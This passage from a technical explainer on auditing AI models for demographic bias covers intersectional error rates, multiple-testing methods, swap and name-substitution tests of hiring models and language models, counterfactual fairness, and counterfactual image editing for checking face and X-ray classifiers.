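Combining race and sex also changes the results for pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35.4% for Black men. Both are well above the 25.9% for race alone. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, whose rate tends to be higher when there are many small groups than when there are a few large ones. The researchers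 conclude that the racial disparities look similar for both sexes.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled Black patients healthy more often than White patients. The rate was higher still for some intersectional groups, such as Hispanic women.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same problem in CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. The user supplies two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which better matches the image.

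Their largest test used 357,167 X-rays from a Boston hospital. The model was more likely to wrongly label patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the error rate was even higher for Black women. Among women, the rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

The groups in which the model missed disease more often also tended to have fewer false alarms. This may reflect the kind of problem that Lotfinia and colleagues found with using one threshold for every group. Lowering the threshold for the groups with more missed disease might reduce some of these gaps, but it would also give those groups more false alarms.

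Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from another hospital. For the three findings they highlight, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did, especially between White men and Black women.

The published p-values, one of which is about 10⁻²⁰⁶, make this comparison look more certain than it is. They appear to come from comparing bootstrap resamples. Researchers can generate as many resamples as they like, and with enough of them, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value. About 5% of the X-rays in that hospital's full collection are of Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it has only about 36 X-rays of Black patients, and few of those would show any one disease in a Black woman. The Boston results come from far more patients, but software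 extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and may have made mistakes.

General-purpose language models can show intersectional gaps too. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. When the models read images with a basic prompt, six of the ten significant differences in accuracy were between races among female patients.

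### Searching a long list of groups

Two sexes, five races and four age bands make 40 intersectional groups, or 89 groups in all if the checker includes broader ones such as women under 25. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, describe a way to search such a list while limiting false alarms:

1. List the groups, and choose a metric and a tolerance, such as an error rate 5 points above the average.
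2. Calculate each group's excess over the average.
3. Use the bootstrap to estimate the standard error of each excess.
4. Calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the true excess is within the tolerance.
5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and flag the groups that remain.

The p-value in step 4 is:

p = 1 − Φ((excess − tolerance) / standard error)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The company's network rejected 40% of the older qualified people in Group B and 21% of all qualified people, an excess of 19 points with a standard error of about 5.9 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the p-value is 1 − Φ((19 − 5) / 5.9), or about 0.009.

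If the checker had tested only four groups and accepted a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit for the smallest p-value would be 0.025 and the method would flag this group. With 89 groups, the limit would be 0.0011, and the method would miss this group unless several others also had low p-values. Testing more groups covers more of those that might face bias, but makes bias against any one of them harder to detect.

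Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants. It flagged nearly every group under 25 for high false positive rates, and among Black defendants it traced the excess mainly to younger people. It also flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25 because a smaller share of those marked as high risk reoffended. The public dispute over COMPAS had centred on race, but checking predictive parity by race alone would have missed this disparity among women.

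The same paper describes how to certify that a group's results are acceptable. This requires stronger evidence than flagging a group, because wrongly clearing a model is usually worse than wrongly flagging it. The method limits the chance that any certificate is wrong. In one simulation, it certified only 15% of the groups with acceptable results when the audit had 100 records, and 71% when it had 1,600. A small audit will therefore fail to certify many groups that the model treats well.

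*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster alternative to the bootstrap. The method starts with equal weights on all records and calculates how much the weights must change to make the gap disappear. If a small change is enough, the data are compatible with no gap. The paper reports more accurate confidence intervals and computing times several orders of magnitude shorter.

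However, they issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test finds no significant gap, even if the auditor had too little data to detect one. Cherian and Candès's certificates are safer because they require evidence that the gap is within the tolerance.

Both methods can find bias only in groups that have already been defined. A computer can propose groups, for example by repeatedly splitting the records wherever error rates differ most. The checker should use half the records to find the groups and the other half to test them. Otherwise the search will pick out groups whose error rates are high by chance, and testing them on the same records will make those chance differences look like bias.

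### Auditing with few queries

An outside auditor may have to ask the model's owner about every case, and the owner may limit the number of queries. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, reduce the number by asking only questions whose answers are still in doubt. The auditor begins with a set of candidate rules for how the model might treat people from different groups, and then works through a pool of people:

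1. Draw one person from each group.
2. If all the remaining rules predict the same comparison between these people, skip them.
3. Otherwise, ask the owner how the model's decisions for them differ. The owner reveals only the differences, such as whether the model favours one person over another.
4. Discard every rule that predicted a different answer.
5. At the end of the pool, use one of the remaining rules to estimate the largest gap in selection rates.

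An auditor who simply sampled 500 people from each of two groups would typically misestimate the gap between them by about 3 percentage points if selection rates were near 50%. In tests on data about reoffending, credit and students, the new method was generally much more accurate than this sampling after 1,000 queries. The method can also show where the gap is largest. On the COMPAS data, the racial gap was wider among people with several previous arrests, though Ajarra and Basu warn that this does not mean the arrests caused the gap.

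A dishonest owner could give false answers to hide bias. A more robust version of the method uses the most common answer to questions about several similar sets of people. In one test where the owner could falsify answers with a probability of 40%, the average error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on the candidate rules. If none of them matches the real model, step 4 can eliminate the best approximations and leave the auditor with a misleading estimate. The tests used small tables of data, and suitable rules are easier to construct for these than for a deep network that reads whole job applications. The method also measures only selection rates, and the auditor must know each person's group.

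### Clustering the errors

Collections of photographs or texts often have no group labels at all. A checker can instead look for slices, which are sets of similar examples on which the model does badly. One common approach uses clustering:

1. Run the network on examples with known outcomes and record its errors.
2. Extract the network's internal features for each example.
3. Group examples that have similar features.
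4. Rank the clusters by error rate.
5. Look through the worst clusters and describe what their examples have in common.

The description in the last step can easily be wrong. Suppose the company finds a cluster of 40 qualified applicants, 24 of whom the network rejected, and a reviewer notices that most of them mention military service. The reviewer might conclude that the network is biased against veterans, but if it rejected 31 of the 150 qualified applicants who mention military service, their rejection rate is 21%, the same as for all qualified applicants. The network rejected veterans in the cluster more often than veterans overall, so something else may explain those rejections.

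*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret such clusters of images. Participants could often find a description that fitted most of the images in a cluster, but the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted the description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same cluster.

Checkers can guard against this by collecting every example that fits the description, including those outside the cluster, and measuring the error rate again. If it is still high, they should confirm it on new data. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that searches for all the examples matching a written description.

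The images in some clusters share nothing that a person can name. The network may have grouped them by image quality, by a combination of many small features, or by something irrelevant to the errors. The checker could still ask samples of people inside and outside such a cluster for their sex, race and age. If one group is much more common inside the cluster than outside it, the checker can test whether the model's error rate for that group differs from its error rate for others.

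## Changing one attribute in tabular and text inputs

A counterfactual test can show whether a rejected applicant would have been invited under a different name, which comparing groups cannot. The simplest version, a swap test, changes only the markers of a protected attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or the value in a "sex" column. It needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. In text and tables, the checker can see exactly what changed, which is harder with edited images.

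### Running a swap test

A swap test has four steps:

1. Choose the markers that signal the attribute.
2. Copy each application and replace only those markers.
3. Run both versions through the network with the same threshold and settings.
4. Compare the two decisions, and count the changes in each direction separately.

At the invented company, the text of an application may contain a name or a club membership that signals the applicant's group. Suppose a checker takes all 400 applications from Group B and replaces these markers with ones typical of Group A. The network's decisions before and after the swap are:

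| | Invited after | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| Invited before | 128 | 4 |
| Rejected before | 18 | 250 |

The network changes 22 of its 400 decisions, a flip rate of 5.5%. Eighteen applicants gain an invitation and four lose one, a net gain of 14. This raises Group B's selection rate from 33% to 36.5%, which closes about a fifth of the 17-point gap with Group A.

McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would readily explain. It leaves out the 378 applications whose decision stayed the same. If the markers favoured neither group, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4:

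p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + C(22,2) + C(22,3) + C(22,4)] / 2²² = 2 × 9,109 / 4,194,304 = 0.004

C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 22 changes are losses, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. The 95% interval for the net effect is about 1.2 to 5.8 points.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the checker treated the originals and copies as 800 unrelated applications, the two-sample proportion test would give a p-value of 0.30. A paired test compares each application with its own copy, so differences in ability between applicants don't add noise.

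The checker should report both the flip rate and the net effect. If 11 decisions had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 5.5%, but the net effect on Group B would be zero and the p-value 1. The decisions about those 22 people would still depend on words irrelevant to the job. Testing Group A's applications with Group B's markers is also worthwhile, because the two groups' applications differ and the effect may differ in size.

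### Counterfactual fairness

A swap test leaves an applicant's education and work history as they were. But someone who had grown up in a different group might have gone to a different school or had different jobs. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that includes these effects. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed too. For a member of Group B with features x, this means:

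P(ŷ(z ← A) = 1 | x, z = B) = P(ŷ(z ← B) = 1 | x, z = B)

Here ŷ(z ← A) is the decision in a world where this person's group is A. Background factors that group membership doesn't affect stay the same in both worlds.

To apply the definition, the checker needs a causal model, which specifies what affects what and by how much. Suppose a simplified network looks only at applicants' experience with a piece of software:

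Group → years of experience → decision

Interest in software → years of experience

Suppose also that schools gave members of Group A two extra years of practice, and that the network invites anyone with at least three years. To find out what would have happened to a member of Group B with two years, the checker follows three steps:

1. Infer the background factor. This person's own interest accounts for both years.
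2. Change the group to A in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The person now has four years of experience, and the network invites them.

The decision changes, so the network is not counterfactually fair. A swap test would miss this, because it would change the applicant's name and leave the two years in place.

A swap test can also flag a network that is counterfactually fair. Suppose the network subtracted two years from the experience of anyone with Group A markers, so that it judged everyone on interest alone. It would be counterfactually fair under the model, but a swap test would change the name without changing the years, and some decisions would flip. Kusner and colleagues describe the same effect in general form. A flip therefore shows that a marker affected a decision, but the checker still has to consider why.

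Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on data from 21,790 students at American law schools. They assumed that race, sex and unobserved knowledge affected students' entrance test scores and grades. A model that did not use race or sex as inputs still predicted different first-year grades when the researchers simulated a change of race, because it relied on test scores and earlier grades. The counterfactually fair models were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.92 or 0.93 depending on the assumptions, compared with 0.89 for the model without race and sex.

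The results depend on a causal model that data usually cannot confirm. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when experiments are possible. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. In the software example, if the advantage from school were six months instead of two years, the network would reject the same applicant in both worlds.

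Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity. In the software example, if both groups are equally interested in software, a network that judges interest alone will select them at equal rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactually fair algorithms satisfy demographic parity in general, and that any algorithm with equal selection rates can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. It makes sense to check an existing network for each property separately, since it could invite a third of each group and still have decided differently about many individuals had their group been different.

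### Proxies that stay in place

Most audits use swaps because few auditors can defend a full causal model. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, shows how much a swap can miss. Barach did not have access to a real hiring system. The main test used a simple model trained on American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. A high predicted income stood in for advancing to the next stage of hiring.

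Barach changed each person's sex, race and age group together to the values treated as privileged (male, White and under 40) and kept education, weekly hours and type of employer the same. This flipped 8.0% of the decisions. Replacing every flipped decision with its counterfactual version raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to education and working hours, which act as proxies because they are correlated with sex and race.

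Only 0.9% of the decisions changed from rejection to approval, so the other 7.1% must have changed from approval to rejection. Correcting every changed decision would cut the approval rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so the impact ratio would improve largely because more people were rejected. This is probably because older people tend to earn more, so the model favoured people over 40, and moving them to the supposedly privileged age group lowered their scores. Changing sex, race and age separately would have revealed this.

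Barach also reports that the size of the change in score identifies flipped decisions with an AUROC of 0.963. A high AUROC is unsurprising, because the same change in score determines which decisions flip.

### Pairs that differ in several ways

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) describes a method developed mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote résumés with no signs of identity, then produced nine variants of each with different personal details. A ranking model scored 100 candidates for each of five jobs.

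The researchers say that each variant changes one characteristic at a time, but their list shows that every variant changes two to four. One variant turns a young man who lives nearby and speaks only French into an older woman who lives far away and also speaks English. If her rank fell, nobody could tell whether sex, age, distance or language was responsible. Distance and language may also be relevant to some jobs.

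Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, depending on the variant. These flip rates can't show whether the ranking model disadvantages anyone, because the study ranked each variant only against other résumés with the same variant. If the model took ten points off every older woman's score, their order would stay the same and no one would leave the top ten. And since there are always ten places, the number of candidates who enter always equals the number who leave, so McNemar's test can never give a significant result.

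A better design would put one altered résumé at a time into the original list of 100 and check whether its rank changed. The study also doesn't measure ordinary noise. Before ranking, a language model reduced each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education, which may have removed many personal details. Some of the flips may come from rewording alone.

### Audits that change the name

Names are convenient markers because almost every application includes one and names have no bearing on ability. Economists have long sent employers matched fictitious applications under different names. In the experiment at 108 large American firms mentioned earlier, a distinctively Black name, compared with a distinctively White one, lowered an applicant's chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

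Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted that design for 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 points. With counts this large, an approximate version of McNemar's test is enough:

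χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a credible explanation.

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured White names. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. Its decisions differed within 15% of pairs, but most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.0 points.

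Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in how developers train them to behave. That is plausible, but the earlier generation consists of a single model. The prompts were also very simple, with a short profile, basic facts about the job and a one-word answer.

### Adding realistic context

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple prompts can hide bias. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove most gaps. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions in every prompt and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture.

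With simple prompts, four open models chose Black and White candidates for interview at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt included details about Meta taken from its careers pages, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In three commercial models, the bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

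The effect of a given detail was hard to predict. The three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered "yes" or "no" with Meta's description in the prompt. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A checker should therefore run the swap test with the employer's exact prompt, because a pass on a simplified prompt is weak evidence about the system in use.

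### Controls for names and chance

A name may suggest someone's social class, age or religion as well as their ethnic group. If a checker replaces a name common among poorer members of Group B with one common among richer members of Group A, the decision could change because of class. To reduce this problem, the checker can ask people what they infer from each name, then choose names from both groups that seem similar in class and age. Each group needs several names because the network may respond unusually to any one of them.

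Other markers have the same weakness. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some résumés and added membership of a college alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse to signal a Black candidate and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. They matched the colleges by city and roughly by academic standing, but acknowledge that a college may still signal prestige or academic focus. Their best evidence that race mattered comes from editing the models' internal features. They used a separate set of texts to locate the directions that encode race, and when they neutralised those directions, the gap between colleges shrank.

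Swapping names within a group shows how often decisions change when the name changes but the group doesn't. Suppose the checker replaces each name in the company's 400 Group B applications with another Group B name, and 10 decisions change, five in each direction. These swaps flip about 2.5% of decisions, so the original flip rate of 5.5% overstates the effect of the group. The net effect remains 14 invitations because the within-group changes cancel out.

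The checker should also run some unchanged applications several times. A simple classifier normally gives almost exactly the same score each time, but language models often choose their words partly at random. If the decisions vary, the checker can run both versions of each application many times and compare how often each gets an invitation. More runs make each comparison more precise, but they aren't a substitute for testing more applications and names.

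### The same audit a year later

A swap test measures a model's behaviour on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to language models from five providers. The models were given a start-up pitch and had to decide whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The test used 36 names, which signalled two genders and six ethnic or national origins, and six universities, three of them elite. Each model received every combination 25 times, which made 5,400 calls per pitch.

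Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available from the same service under the same identifier. The pattern of bias differed even though the prompts were identical. The table shows four of the nine effects that Facchini measured. Each effect is the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, and a positive number means that the founder described in the first column received more on average.

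| | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005), but it is less certain which effects changed. The drop for French names is highly significant if each call counts as separate evidence, but the comparison uses only six French names and six White American ones. When Facchini treated each name as the unit of evidence and corrected for the nine tests, the p-value for that drop was 0.13, and no single effect changed significantly.

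The results also call for caution because nobody had checked what people infer from the 36 names. The 2025 responses included no record of which model produced them, so Facchini had to rely on the code that requested the model. The most consistent bias favoured elite universities, and university prestige is not a protected attribute, although women also received more money in every run.

Replacing a model can also move a bias to a different part of the decision. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who monitored only the amounts given to funded founders would have thought the bias had shrunk.

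Test results can change over time even when the provider has not altered the model. The elite-university effect in GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 within five weeks, but it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. An organisation that buys access to a model should keep a fixed set of test pairs, record the model version with every response, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes something. Running the set twice in one week would show how much the results vary without such a change.

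### Searching for discriminatory pairs

Swapping markers in real applications tests only the applications the checker already has. Software researchers have built tools that search for more pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but get different decisions. Most of these tools work on tabular data.

Themis, from 2017, generated random inputs, tried different values of the protected attribute in each, and estimated how often the decision changed. Aequitas, from 2018, also began at random, but then made small changes to the inputs that had produced a flip, because others are often nearby. (A toolkit for calculating group metrics has the same name.) ADF, from 2020, was designed for neural networks. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each feature:

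1. Start from a varied sample of real records.
2. Change features other than the protected attribute to move each record closer to the boundary between the two decisions, until swapping the attribute flips the decision.
3. Make small changes to the features with the least influence on the output, to find more flips nearby.

EIDIG, from 2021, made this search faster by calculating gradients less often.

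The main objection is that many of the pairs are unrealistic. A search that keeps every column within its allowed range can still produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience. The network may never have learned anything useful about such combinations, and no real applicant will be affected. LIMI, from 2023, is designed to avoid this by searching among records from a second model trained to generate realistic ones.

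Even with realistic records, the number of pairs found is a poor measure of bias, because it depends on how long the search runs and doesn't show what share of an employer's applicants face a problem. The searches are more useful for suggesting where to look. If a search found many flips among people with long career breaks, the employer could run an ordinary swap test on every real application that mentions one and report the flip rate.

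### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some legal scholars and philosophers object to the idea behind all these tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to detect discrimination by measuring the effect of race on how otherwise identical people are treated. In her view, calling an act discriminatory partly means judging it wrong, and that judgement requires an account of what race means in a society and what counts as fair.

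Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at causal models, which assume that one can change a single link and leave the others as they were. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal analyst might model department choice as an effect of sex, then hold it fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex on admission.

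Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it to being Catholic, where going to Mass and accepting the Pope's authority help make Catholicism what it is, rather than being effects of a separate Catholic trait. If an analyst removed all of these to isolate the effect of being Catholic, it is unclear what would remain.

They add that an isolated physical trait could not explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but this would not raise the same concern as rejecting women, because earlobes don't affect how society treats people.

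Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "race" is shorthand for many more specific things, and an experiment can change one of them even if nobody could change them all. For example, changing the name on an application alters the perception of race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly treat it as equivalent to disparate treatment. They stress that it matters whether this is right, because such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

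The reply seems sufficient for a narrow claim about a trained network. The checker can change a name and leave every other word alone, and if the decision changes, the name caused the change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves accept that one can vary what a decision-maker is told about a particular person and observe the result.

Their objection is stronger when the checker has to decide what counts as a marker. Suppose an applicant captained a women's football team. Replacing "women's" with "men's" keeps the evidence of leadership, but the two teams may have different standing, and a man with the same history otherwise might not have joined a team at all. The same problem arises with a career break to look after children. To decide whether to keep, remove or change the break, the checker needs a view on which differences between men's and women's lives an employer may count against an applicant.

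A checker can run more than one version of the test, for example changing only names in one and names, clubs and career breaks in another, and list the exact edits with each result. Someone else can then verify a claim that replacing these names changed 22 decisions. A claim that group membership caused those decisions also depends on how the group is defined and how well the names represent it.

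## Changing one attribute in images

Changing one attribute is harder in a photograph than in a job application, where a checker can replace the name and leave every other word as it was. The signs of a person's sex include the jawline, brow, skin texture, hairline and facial hair, which cover thousands of pixels that also show age, expression and lighting. In an X-ray, nobody can point to the pixels that show race. There is also no second photograph of the same person with another sex or race.

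Software therefore has to generate the second image. The software may change more than the intended attribute, and the model being tested may respond to the extra changes.

### Moving through a generator's internal space

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. After training, the generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Small changes to the numbers make small changes to the image, such as slightly longer hair.

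Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used a GAN to make matched sets of faces:

1. Generate 5,000 faces from random vectors and have people rate each one for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the ratings from the vectors. This gives a direction in which the attribute changes.
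3. Remove from each direction any part that it shares with the directions for other attributes.
4. Start from a new vector *z* and move along the adjusted direction *v*, to *z* + *c* × *v*, where *c* sets the size of the change.

Without step 3, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The method is meant to hold fixed the attributes that people rated, but anything they did not rate can change.

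These faces are synthetic. To edit a real photograph, the checker first has to find a vector that reproduces it, and the reproduction may already differ from the original. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows examples in which this step alone altered a person's profile, eyes or hair.

### Instructing a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Some versions can edit a real photograph according to a written instruction, such as "make this person a woman", without needing thousands of ratings. The instruction can also ask for everything else to stay the same, but other details may still change.

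*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes edits meant to change only the face, with instructions to keep the background, posture and clothing the same. Across 480 pairs of images, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The edits were therefore mostly confined to the face, but this measurement can't show whether a face also became older or began to smile.

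### Generating from a causal model

A causal model of an image includes a graph showing which attributes affect one another and the image. To change one attribute, the software follows the same three steps as a test of counterfactual fairness, then generates a new image. If the graph is right and the generator follows it, attributes that don't depend on the changed one should stay the same, as should everything that the attributes in the graph don't explain.

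*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) applies this to models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. Its graph treats sex, age, race, lung size and fluid as causes of the image. For each patient, the software generates 16 X-rays, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. Comparing a model's scores on these X-rays could reveal that it adds the same amount to every man's score. The AUROC for either sex would not show this bias.

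The approaches can also be combined. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), for example, adds a causal graph to a diffusion model that normally takes only text.

### When the edit changes too much

The main problem with changing one attribute in an image is that the edit can change others too. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) used StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces, to change people's apparent sex for a test of smile classifiers. Making a face more feminine also exaggerated the smile and darkened the lipstick, while making it more masculine added wrinkles. If a classifier then switched from "not smiling" to "smiling", it might have been right about the edited face. Anyone who trusted the edit could mistake this effect for sex bias in the classifier.

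Shukla also found that edits to a smile, eye colour or hair could change the clothing, background or lighting. Generators learn which features occur together in their training photographs and tend to change those features together. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), editing a photograph of a woman to make her look male removed her make-up but kept her long hair, because the training photographs included long-haired men. A gender edit in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals* shortened the hair. A classifier that relies on hair length might therefore pass a test that uses the first editor and fail one that uses the second.

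Editing software makes more unwanted changes to images of some groups than others. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that editing software lightened skin in 72% to 75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people. It also changed the apparent race of 14% of Indian people and 1% of White people. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most editors followed instructions about equally well for each sex and skin tone, but made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially dark-skinned men's. Checking only whether the requested edit worked would miss these changes.

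Shukla's alternative is to add noise too faint for people to notice. A second classifier learns to recognise sex from the same internal features that the smile classifier uses. The noise is then calculated to make the sex classifier wrong:

edited image = original + ε × sign(gradient of the sex classifier's error)

Here ε is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. If the smile prediction changes too, the two classifiers probably rely on some of the same features. The noise leaves clothing and make-up unchanged, but it also leaves the person's visible sex unchanged, and it may change the smile prediction for reasons unrelated to sex. The method therefore gives weak evidence of what the classifier would predict for someone of another sex. Shukla used the images mainly to retrain biased classifiers.

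Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to generators more broadly in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, because using a generator means explaining one opaque model with another. Their method finds the pixels that led a classifier to call a similar scan diseased, then shifts a small patch of a healthy-looking scan towards those values until the classification changes. This avoids the generator's biases, but it doesn't replace a counterfactual test for bias because it changes the diagnosis rather than a protected attribute.

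### Checking the editor

A checker should test the editing software before using it to test a model. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three measures. Suppose F(x, a, a′) is the result of editing image *x* to change an attribute from *a* to *a′*:

- **Null edit:** keep the attribute as it is. F(x, a, a) should match *x*.
- **Reversal:** change the attribute, then change it back. F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a) should match *x*.
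- **Effectiveness:** a separate classifier should recognise *a′* in the edited image.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) scores the first two by adding up the differences between pixels. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that software that always returned the original image would score perfectly on both. It would fail only on effectiveness. Real editing software has a milder version of this trade-off, because preserving more of the original tends to weaken the requested change.

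An editor can pass all three checks and still be unsuitable. Suppose it adds lipstick whenever it turns a man into a woman, and removes it when it reverses the edit. The null edit and the reversal would look perfect, and the lipstick might help the separate classifier recognise a woman. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also warns that good scores on these measures do not establish that an edit is causally valid.

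The checker must therefore also measure attributes that should not change, such as age, expression, glasses and hair length, before and after the edit. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds measures of how realistic the image is and how little it changed overall. Software can take many of these measurements, but a classifier that confuses long hair with being female would make the same mistake when checking the edits. Human raters can help catch such mistakes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), Jung, Yu and colleagues kept only 230 of 720 edited pairs of celebrity photographs after human review.

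The null edit also helps test the model itself. If a smile classifier changes its prediction for 80 of 1,000 photographs after a sex edit, but also for 50 after a null edit, much of the 8% flip rate could come from regenerating the images. Comparing the sex edit with the null edit is better than comparing it with the original photograph, because both edited images have been through the generator.

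### What synthetic faces showed about skin tone

Balakrishnan and colleagues used their matched faces to re-examine *Gender Shades*, which had found that classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. They trained two classifiers to predict people's sex and saw the same pattern on a replica of that study's photographs of parliamentarians. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two sexes. Since these people don't exist, they used the majority view of human annotators as the correct answer. They discarded unrealistic faces, ambiguous faces and children, which left 5,335 faces.

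On these faces, skin tone had no consistent effect when the other attributes matched. The classifiers made more errors on women, particularly women with short hair. Age, facial hair and make-up also affected the error rate. The researchers argue that an effect of hair length looked like an effect of skin tone in the parliamentary photographs because almost none of the light-skinned women in them had short hair.

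The results from the photographs suggest training on more images of dark-skinned women, while the results from the synthetic faces suggest training on more images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

Unintended edits weaken part of this result. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may explain why long hair did not increase errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. The classifiers could have used the earrings to label these faces as female, which would hide a real effect of skin tone. Nobody had rated earrings, so the team could not adjust for them.

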